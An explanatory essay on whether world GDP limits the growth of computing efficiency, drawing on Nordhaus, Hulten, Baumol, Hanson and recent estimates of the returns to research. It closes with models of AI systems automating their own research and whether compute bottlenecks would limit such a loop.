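In Nordhaus's price series, the median cost of a calculation fell about 190 billion-fold between the 1940s and 2000–2006. An economy growing 3% a year would have grown about sixfold in that time.

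Computing efficiency grew at near 3% a year in a few cases, including the period before the 1940s, though the evidence for that period is thin. By Davidson's figures, world GDP growth was below 3% until shortly after 1900, so computing efficiency may have grown slightly faster than the economy even in the era of adding machines.

Ordinary processors also improved by an average of 3% a year between 2015 and 2022, though that figure depends on one benchmark. Nearly half of textbook algorithms improved little or not at all. Slow economic growth is a poor explanation for either, since Dennard scaling had ended and some algorithms were already as good as they could be. World growth also changed far less between 2000 and 2022 than the rate of processor improvement did.

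### Why fast computing adds little to GDP

A sector can improve by tens of percent a year while GDP grows at 3%, because GDP growth is an average over everything the economy produces. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to weight that average. To a first approximation,

contribution to GDP growth = sector's share of the economy × growth in its efficiency

If computing makes up 1% of the economy and its efficiency grows by 40% a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth. The other 99% then has to improve by only about 2.6% a year for the total to reach 3%. (Strictly, the share is the sector's sales divided by GDP. Sales to other businesses count, so the shares of all sectors add up to more than one.)

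Hulten's rule is accurate only for small changes, because a sector's share changes as its product gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that sectors that improve slowly can take up more and more of total spending. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but the barber's wage has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so haircuts become expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying haircuts anyway, the slow sector's share of spending grows and the average growth rate falls, which is called Baumol's effect.

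Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives a formula for how fast the weights change. With two sectors whose efficiency grows at rates h₁ and h₂, the ratio of the first sector's share to the second's has a log growth rate of

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the relative price of computing falls by 1%, buyers increase the quantity of computing relative to other things by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, and computing's share of spending falls.

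The table applies this to the earlier example, in which computing starts at 1% of the economy and improves by 40% a year while everything else improves by 2.6%.

| σ | Computing's share after ten years | Its contribution to growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.06 points |
| 1 | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 1.0 points |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely efficient computing would raise total output by only about 1%, or 2% if the resources it freed moved to other sectors. The gain is small because people would still need everything else, which economists often call "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

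The evidence on σ is mixed. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across up to 90 categories of US consumption. Over 1929–2012, categories whose relative prices fell tended to lose share, which suggests a σ below 1. Over 1990–2013 they tended to gain share, but the relation was not statistically significant. Information goods as a group also gained share in every period he examined. Computers' share rose from about 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is what the formula gives if σ is 1.25 and their price falls by 10% a year relative to other goods. That extra 0.6% of spending would add only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

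Baumol's effect has been small overall. In a group of industries with reliable price data, Nordhaus found that changing shares reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and by only 0.015 points when petrol was excluded. Fast progress in computing hasn't pulled GDP growth far above 3% mainly because computing's share of GDP is small.

### Exponentially more computing for steady gains

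Users may also get less and less out of each additional operation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. In each one, performance rose by a roughly constant amount every time computing power rose tenfold:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Yearly growth in computing power used | Variation in performance explained |
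|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% |

Under this relation, exponential growth in computing power gives linear progress. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, so their expected gain was 0.14 × 242 = 34 Elo points a year. They gained about 38. If their computing power had grown at 3% a year, the expected gain would have been about 3 points a year.

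In weather forecasting, computing power has grown far more than accuracy. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, while its average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Nearly halving the error is valuable to farmers and power companies, but it does not increase GDP by anything close to a trillion-fold.

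Some of these results are fragile. The protein-folding estimate rests on five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported how much computing they used. Its growth rate of 145% a year is not statistically significant. The oil estimate comes from one company, because three others lacked usable data, and it excludes a downward trend of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. The estimated gains from computing power also include some of the gains from better programs, since both improved over the same years. In an earlier comparison, Grace attributed only about half of the progress in chess to hardware.

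The logarithmic relation is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. Thompson and colleagues found that power laws, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent, fitted about as well. The exponents were small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, computing power that grows at 0.32 a year, as it did in chess, makes performance grow at 0.016 a year, which happens to be slower than GDP growth.

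The measured return also depends on the unit. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so the odds rise as roughly the 0.6th power of computing power. Returns are much better when measured by the odds of winning than by Elo points. Degrees of forecast error can't be similarly converted into dollars of GDP, so these studies can't give the exact economic return on computing. They make it plausible that the return grows much more slowly than the number of operations.

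### The value of an operation

Another version of the GDP bound says that the economic value of each operation can't outgrow GDP. Let Y be world GDP, s the share of it that people spend on computing, and C the number of operations performed in a year. The average value of an operation is then

v = sY / C

Taking logarithms gives ln v = ln s + ln Y − ln C, and the growth rates follow by differentiating with respect to time:

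g_v = g_s + g_Y − g_C

For v to grow faster than GDP (Y), s has to grow faster than C. But s can't exceed one, so if it starts at 1%, it can rise at most 100-fold. Spread over 50 years, that is a log growth rate of 0.09 a year. Once s stops rising, v can grow faster than Y only if C shrinks, that is, if the world performs fewer operations each year.

This version of the bound is therefore true in the long run, but C has been growing quickly and v has been falling. In Epoch AI's sales data for AI chips, quarterly spending rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while the computing power sold rose about 40-fold. With world GDP growing at 0.03 a year, and assuming that owners run new chips for as many hours as old ones, the equation becomes

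g_v = 0.97 + 0.03 − 1.34 = −0.34

The value of an operation fell by about 29% a year even though spending on these chips grew far faster than the economy. For computers in general, there have been long periods when the share did not rise. Nordhaus found that computers and their accessories fell from 0.7% of the value of US private capital in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, while computation became vastly cheaper.

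In these calculations v is what buyers pay per operation, so it is the inverse of operations per dollar. The growth rate of efficiency is then −g_v, or

g_E = g_C − g_s − g_Y

An upper limit on the growth of v is therefore a *lower* limit on the growth of efficiency. If the computing power sold keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year (g_C = 0.92), operations per dollar would have to grow at 0.89 a year to keep computing's share of GDP constant. If efficiency grows more slowly than that, either the share has to rise or the growth in computing power has to slow.

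Computing's share of world GDP is rising for now. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. That would raise their capital spending from roughly 0.3% of world GDP to a little under 1%, though not all of it buys computing equipment. If a share of 0.3% doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about eight years, so growth this fast can't last long.

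### What GDP leaves out

Both comparisons depend on GDP being a fair measure of output, but GDP misses part of what computing provides. Statisticians find it hard to put a price on better quality, and they value a free service at zero. A smartphone includes a map, a torch and a weather forecast that used to cost money. In 2015 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that people failed to appreciate Silicon Valley's contribution because nobody had a good way to measure it.

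Nordhaus replies that most of the benefit should appear in GDP anyway. In 2002 businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States. If software helps an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, the gain appears in the airline's output, even if statisticians misprice the software.

That leaves consumers, whose purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. If official figures understated quality improvements in these products by as much as 10 points a year, they would understate overall growth by 0.25 points. (The paper has 0.025, which must be a slip.)

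To value free online services, Nordhaus assumes that 245 million American adults each spend half an hour a day online for personal reasons, and that this time is worth $9 an hour more than what it replaced. He calculates a total value of $135 billion a year, but his assumptions give about $400 billion, or 2.2% of US GDP in 2015. If all of that value appeared over 20 years, growth was about 0.1 percentage points a year higher than measured.

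Estimates can be larger if they count the full benefit to users, as some economists do, instead of its value at the margin. Nordhaus objects that earlier inventions such as antibiotics and indoor plumbing also brought benefits far above their price, so recent growth is not obviously more understated than older growth. The correction would still have to be implausibly large for the GDP bound to hold. If output had grown at 0.40 a year, as AI chip performance per dollar did, the economy would have become about 3,000 times as large in 20 years.

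### Hanson's model of an economy run by machines

Under Hulten's rule, computing would speed up GDP growth only if its share of the economy became large. This could happen if computers did most of the work that people now do, since wages make up a large part of the economy.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, works this out with a standard growth model. Output depends on technology, labour, ordinary capital and computers. At first computers only assist human workers. Once they are cheap enough, machines can also replace them, and the economy can build as many as it wants. The steady growth rate is

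g_Y = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ reflect the importance of human labour, ordinary capital and computers. The denominator is below one because higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again.

Hanson takes a = 0.01, n = 0.015 and p = 0.35, which means that computer prices halve every two years.

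| | α | β | γ | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers assist people | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4.3% |
| Machines replace people | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 45% |

At 45% a year, the economy doubles every 18 months. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the result as 40%. Computer prices fall at the same rate in both rows. The rows differ because computers take over labour's weight in the economy, so their rapid improvement counts for 27% instead of 2%.

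In this model, the economy grows faster than computing efficiency, so the past GDP growth rate of 3% can't be used to infer a ceiling on efficiency growth. The value of each unit of computing still falls at a rate of 0.35 a year, because the amount of computing grows at 0.80 a year, faster than output.

The result is sensitive to the pace of hardware progress. The formula would give 37% growth if computer prices fell at 0.28 a year, the long-run rate for AI chips, but only about 8% if they fell at 0.03 a year.

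The main objection is that weak links, the tasks machines can't do, may limit growth. Hanson's production formula has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so computers keep their 27% weight however abundant they become. If σ were below 1, those tasks would take a growing share of income and hold growth down. Hanson does consider a case in which people insist on human service for some jobs. If those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But that weight is fixed, so the case doesn't capture Baumol's effect, under which the weight would keep rising.

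Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their model around weak links. They estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, but conclude that weak links greatly slow any growth explosion. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they project that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

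Hanson also assumes that people can build machine workers instantly and that the machines never wear out. On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that faster growth speeds up invention. In a variant where technology improves with experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 is enough to make growth accelerate without limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that rapid growth doesn't require computer prices to fall. At 2023 hardware prices, and on a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, enough hardware to do one person's work costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and society invested at least a fifth of its output, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year without any technical progress, because it could keep adding AI workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative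 AI*, also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models.

All of these results assume machines that can do nearly any job. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They say that regulation or shortages of land, energy or capital, among other things, could prevent it. Forecasts of the date have a poor record so far. Hanson cites his own 1998 projection that the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025. It grew by about 3% in 2025, though Hanson had warned that the uncertainty was large.

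### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. For practical purposes, he sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year. In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because capital accounts for an increasing share of production.

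Nordhaus derived seven signs that should appear as an economy approaches that point, and compared them with US data.

| Expected sign | US record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with fast-falling prices | slight shift the other way, 1929–2012 | fails |
| Productivity growth accelerates | slight downward trend, 1949–2014 | fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | passes |
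| Capital gets cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | fails |
| Capital grows much faster than output | fell relative to output, 1960–2012 | fails |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | about 5% in 1960, 10% in 2012 | passes |
| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | fails |

In the simulation, growth takes off when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near.

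The tests are good evidence that computing had not transformed the economy by about 2013, but weaker evidence about what comes next. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts them as evidence against an early singularity, but objects that they use a fairly small amount of short-term data and rely on strong assumptions about how technology changes. The assumption of gradual substitution matters most. In Hanson's simplest model, growth stays at 4.3% until machines become cheap enough to replace workers and then jumps, so most of Nordhaus's signs would be absent just before the jump. Even in a gradual version of that model, the share of job types done by machines could rise from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

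One of the signs, the ratio of capital to output, may also point the wrong way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* leaves it out because automated growth could eventually let each unit of capital produce more, which would lower the ratio.

The Stanford tracker follows 12 indicators, three of them taken from Nordhaus. Its July 2026 update rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive evidence overall. Output growth and productivity growth were both rated neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, much the same trends that had passed Nordhaus's tests. They were rated strong partly because the tracker compares recent values with their 2010 level, so the continuation of an old upward trend counts as evidence of change.

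## Whether limits on research and spending tie future growth to world GDP

Computing gets more efficient because people are paid to improve it. The remaining argument for a GDP bound is that if the money and researchers going into computing can't outgrow the world economy for long, world GDP may limit future efficiency growth, even though it hasn't limited past growth.

### The research equation

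Economists often describe the link between research and progress with an equation from the 1990s, which Tadepalli applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it increases per year. R is research input, the effort that goes into finding improvements, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for some researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

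Dividing both sides by A gives the log growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If R stays constant while A rises, g_A falls. To keep g_A steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ × g_R and the second at β × g_A, so

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If efficiency and research input have both grown at fairly steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so there is no need to measure λ and β separately.

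A single increase in the research budget speeds up progress for a while and leaves efficiency permanently higher than it would have been, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Efficiency keeps growing exponentially only if the budget keeps growing.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured R for computer chips. They added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

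The r of 5 for chips is very high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found a β of 3.4, which corresponds to an r of 0.3, and their estimates for corn yields correspond to an r of 0.14 to 0.22. Each chip researcher contributed only an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971 because chip research grew so fast. People often cite the 18-fold rise as a sign that the field was running out of ideas, but the high r suggests otherwise.

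The 18-fold figure depends on which spending counts. Firms such as IBM and Samsung do many kinds of research, so Bloom and colleagues used each firm's mix of patents to estimate how much of its research concerned chips. Their narrowest count of the industry's research gives an 8-fold rise and an r of about 7, and their broadest gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects the company's own growth.

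Transistor counts are also not quite the same as efficiency. Operations per joule have grown at about 0.3 a year since 2000. If research kept growing at 6.8% a year, r would be a little over 4 by this measure.

### If research could grow only as fast as the economy

If R could grow at only 3% a year and r were 5, chip efficiency would settle at a growth rate of 0.15 a year and double every 4.6 years. That is much slower than Moore's law but still five times the growth rate of world GDP. Efficiency would grow at the same rate as GDP only if r were about 1.

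The limit is tighter than this if research needs people, because wages rise too. World GDP grows partly because there are more workers and partly because each worker produces more, and wages tend to rise with output per worker. If research spending stays at a fixed share of GDP and grows 3% a year while researchers' wages grow 2%, the number of researchers it can pay for grows only about 1% a year. This is why Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages instead of consumer prices.

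| Returns to research | Efficiency growth if R grows 3% a year | Efficiency growth if R grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| r = 5 (chips) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| r = 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| r = 0.3 (US economy) | 0.009 | 0.003 |

With an r of 1 and rising wages, efficiency would eventually grow more slowly than GDP.

AI research also uses a lot of computing power, which gets cheaper while wages rise. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. Suppose total spending grows 3% a year, the number of researchers grows 1%, and chips improve only 5%, as in the table. The computing power this spending buys then grows 8% a year. With computing weighted at two thirds and people at one third, research input grows 5.7% a year. If r is about 1 for AI software, software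 efficiency also grows at 0.057 a year, and the 0.05 from chips brings the total to about 0.11.

By this crude calculation, if spending stayed at a fixed share of GDP, AI efficiency would grow at perhaps a tenth of its recent rate, which would still be three or four times as fast as the economy.

The slowdown would also arrive much sooner in software than in chips. The next table shows solutions to the research equation, with λ equal to 1, when the growth of research suddenly drops to 3% a year. Chips start at the Moore's law rate of 0.35 a year, with an r of 5, and AI software starts at Tadepalli's pooled rate of 0.92 a year, with an r of 1.

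| Years after the drop | Chips, growth rate | AI software, growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Eventually | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Chip makers could keep improving chips at well above the eventual rate for decades, because ideas in that industry get harder to find only slowly. In software, growth would nearly halve within a year. With a λ below 1, both slowdowns would be more gradual.

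### How long spending can outrun GDP

For now, spending on AI is growing much faster than the economy. The number of years it can do so is easy to bound. If annual spending S grows at a rate g_S and world GDP Y grows at g_Y, spending equals the whole of GDP after

ln(Y/S) / (g_S − g_Y) years

According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on AI chips had reached $240 billion a year by the end of 2025 and was growing at a log rate of about 1.0 a year. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, or 500 times as much. If that rate continued while world GDP grew at a log rate of 0.03 a year, spending would pass 10% of world GDP after about four years, around the end of 2029. It would equal world GDP after ln(500)/(1.0 − 0.03) = 6.4 years, in 2032.

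The starting level hardly matters, since a budget a tenth as large would reach the same point only 2.4 years later. The growth rate matters more. Halving it to 0.5 a year would stretch the 6.4 years to 13. Research budgets at individual companies are growing at similar rates. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown at a rate of 1.3 a year since late 2022, or 3.7-fold each year. At that rate, a company spending $10 billion a year would be spending all of world GDP in seven and a half years.

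None of this will happen, because investors would stop and electricity and chips would run short long before then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the things that may come to limit AI computing. So this version of the GDP bound is right about spending, and the limit is probably years rather than decades away.

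Raising the share of GDP spent on research can still increase efficiency a great deal before that share levels off. In the long run, efficiency scales as R^r, where R is research spending. If research spending rose 50-fold as a share of GDP and then stopped rising, an r of 1 would make efficiency about 50 times as high as it would otherwise have been, and an r of 5 would make it about 300 million times as high. The chip industry's history roughly fits an r of 5. Its research rose 18-fold, which implies a 1.9 million-fold gain, and transistor counts rose about 3 million-fold over the same years.

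### Whether buyers would pay for further progress

Companies also need a reason to spend. *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that weak demand could stall progress well before limits on technology or total wealth do.

The argument depends on who would buy the improved product. Suppose a device costs $10 to make, and research could reduce that to $5. If 30 people would each pay $100 for it, the saving is worth only $150, which won't fund much research. If 300 people would each pay $10, the saving is worth $1,500. People who would pay only $1 add nothing, because the device would still be too expensive for them. So even if research promises a spectacular result in 30 years, progress needs a series of larger and poorer groups of buyers along the way. Each group must be close enough to the last in what it can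 pay that the next price cut pays for itself.

Exponential growth also requires buyers to keep wanting the same proportional improvement however much they already have, which is doubtful, according to the post. Tripling a drive's capacity is worth a lot to someone who can store only a few files, but little once everything fits. New uses, such as far more extensive backups, could revive demand, but then several technologies have to advance together, and a delay in any one reduces demand for the rest.

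Commenters replied that money not spent on computers would go to other technologies, and that economic growth would later make the postponed research cheaper relative to total income. One commenter calculated that halving the share of GDP spent on computer research for ten years would delay a goal 30 years away by less than two years. The delay is short because, in a growing economy, most of the research happens near the end of the period.

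Demand for computing has not weakened since 2014. Few people needed more storage for personal photographs, but AI created a market for as much computing power as chip makers could supply. This supports the commenters, although the post had allowed for a new use emerging, and its point about intermediate sales still applies. AI companies' spending can keep growing several-fold a year only if each generation of models earns enough, or is expected to earn enough, to pay for the next.

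### A toy model of machines that do research

The limit described so far assumes that research input comes from human researchers and purchased computing. If an AI system could do research, efficiency gains would also increase research input, because the same hardware could run more copies of the system.

In a toy model of such a loop, let x be all the research done so far and I the system's ability. The system does research at a rate equal to its ability, so dx/dt = I, and its ability depends on past research as I = x^a. As in Kurzweil's equations with constant resources, the pattern of growth depends on whether a is less than, equal to or greater than 1.

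| Exponent a | How ability grows |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | as the square root of time |
| 1/2 | in proportion to time |
| 2/3 | as the square of time |
| 1 | exponentially |
| Above 1 | to infinity by a finite date |

If ability rises only with the logarithm of x, almost nothing happens. After a million units of time it has not even reached 17.

Sceptics can use this model to argue against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems would improve themselves faster and faster. Creative work usually has diminishing returns, so *a* should be below 1, and then growth is slower than exponential.

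But the exponent can exceed 1. An exponent of 1 means that doubling all past research doubles ability. If each new idea instead improves ability by some percentage, returns can be much higher, at least for a while, so the exponent has to be estimated from data. In semiconductors, research investment has grown exponentially, but much more slowly than chip output. Bloom and colleagues' rates of 0.068 a year for research and 0.35 a year for chip output imply that the exponent a is about 5.

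When λ is 1, the toy model's a equals r, because solving the research equation makes efficiency proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, apart from a starting value that soon stops mattering. The threshold in the table is therefore r = 1. Although chips had an r of 5, their efficiency did not run away to infinity, because better chips don't do chip research by themselves. People still had to do most of the work and build the factories.

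### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (r = 0.63). The second doubling then needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r = 1.7), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months.

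Even a loop that slows down over time can be fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in just under a year.

Published estimates of r for software are mostly not far from 1.

| Field | Measure of research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
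| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI) | researchers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI) | researchers | 1.6 | |
| SAT solvers (Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI) | researchers | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming (Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI) | researchers | 1.1 | |
| Chess (Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI) | researchers | 0.8 | |
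| Running language models (Tadepalli) | staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

(Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding successful actions. The figure for it concerns how much data training needs, not how much computation.)

All of these estimates depend heavily on how the researcher counts R. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, which came from computer vision and which language models now rely on. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of R and so raise the estimate of r.

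Tadepalli's estimate of r depends heavily on whose headcount is used. Tadepalli uses a headcount growth rate of 0.86 a year, based on OpenAI and a few other leading laboratories, but notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the estimate of r would be 4.4 instead of 1.07. The right figure depends on how much the leading laboratories borrow from everyone else, which nobody has measured.

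### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most of this work assumes that AI systems already do all AI research. Tadepalli instead asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of the tasks, with the hardware and the number of human researchers fixed. In the model, progress accelerates only if two conditions both hold.

The first concerns efficiency, or how much research each unit of computing power can do on the tasks that AI handles. The returns to research on efficiency are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The second concerns capability, or the share of tasks that AI can do at all. If efficiency rises but that share grows too slowly, the tasks left to humans slow overall progress, as in Baumol's effect. Capability growth alone isn't enough either, because if AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, the company has to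 spread the same computing power over more tasks.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the estimated returns for capability are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

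Both central estimates exceed 1, but efficiency only just does. Tadepalli drew values for all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it comes from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The breakdown of the uncertainty is more useful. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else together. Progress never accelerates in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it accelerates in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

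The central estimate is fragile. Excluding the outlying estimate of 0.09 from the pooled rate would raise the returns to 1.26, while counting the computing used in experiments as research input would lower them to 0.80. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the price data behind half of the efficiency rate start in April 2024.

Whether r is above or below 1 also matters less than the debate suggests, because progress accelerates very slowly when r is just above 1. The next table shows how long the rate of progress would take to rise tenfold from 0.92 a year if AI did all the research and λ were 1.

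| r | Gain in efficiency needed first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2 quadrillion-fold | 15 years |
| 1.26 | 70,000-fold | 5 years |
| 1.89 | 130-fold | 2 years |

With an r of 1.07, growth is close to exponential, and software would almost certainly hit some limit before improving 2 quadrillion-fold. With an r of 1.89, growth would accelerate dramatically. Chan and colleagues reach a similar figure of about a year and a half for a tenfold speed-up if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress.

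Cunningham and colleagues address this question by estimating how much AI already speeds up its own development. They measure AI ability in points on an index of test results, and calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. By their estimates, the effect is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger.

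### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers with only as much computing power as a thousand human researchers use might spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli's model does not include experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect of limited computing with a standard formula, in which research input is labour raised to the power 1/3 times computing raised to the power 2/3. If the computing available for experiments is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. The value of r that matters for acceleration is then a third of the usual one. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of the range falls from 3.21 to 1.07, just above 1.

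Other formulas are harsher, because they put an absolute cap on what labour can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which research input is

(½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is computing for experiments, both start at 1, and ρ is −0.2. (The equal weights are an assumption that reproduces its result.) As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research input approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would thus make progress only about 30 times as fast. A speed-up of 30 times would still be extraordinary, but it couldn't keep increasing.

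The formula's main parameter, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at AI companies, is very uncertain. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu. If all research computing counts, the elasticity is 2.58, so more labour can largely make up for scarce computing. If only experiments near the size of the largest models count, it is about zero, so extra labour achieves nothing without more computing. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without halting progress, which favours the first estimate. But laboratories have always been able to run only a few experiments at the largest scale, so this history is weaker evidence about the second.

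Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new training method needs half as much computation, the same hardware can run twice as many tests of a given kind. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because extrapolation from very small models already works in some cases, but researchers learn little about the largest models from other small experiments.

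Some delays don't depend on the amount of hardware. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some experiments can't start until others finish. Ho and Whitfill point out that the research equation leaves out these delays, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

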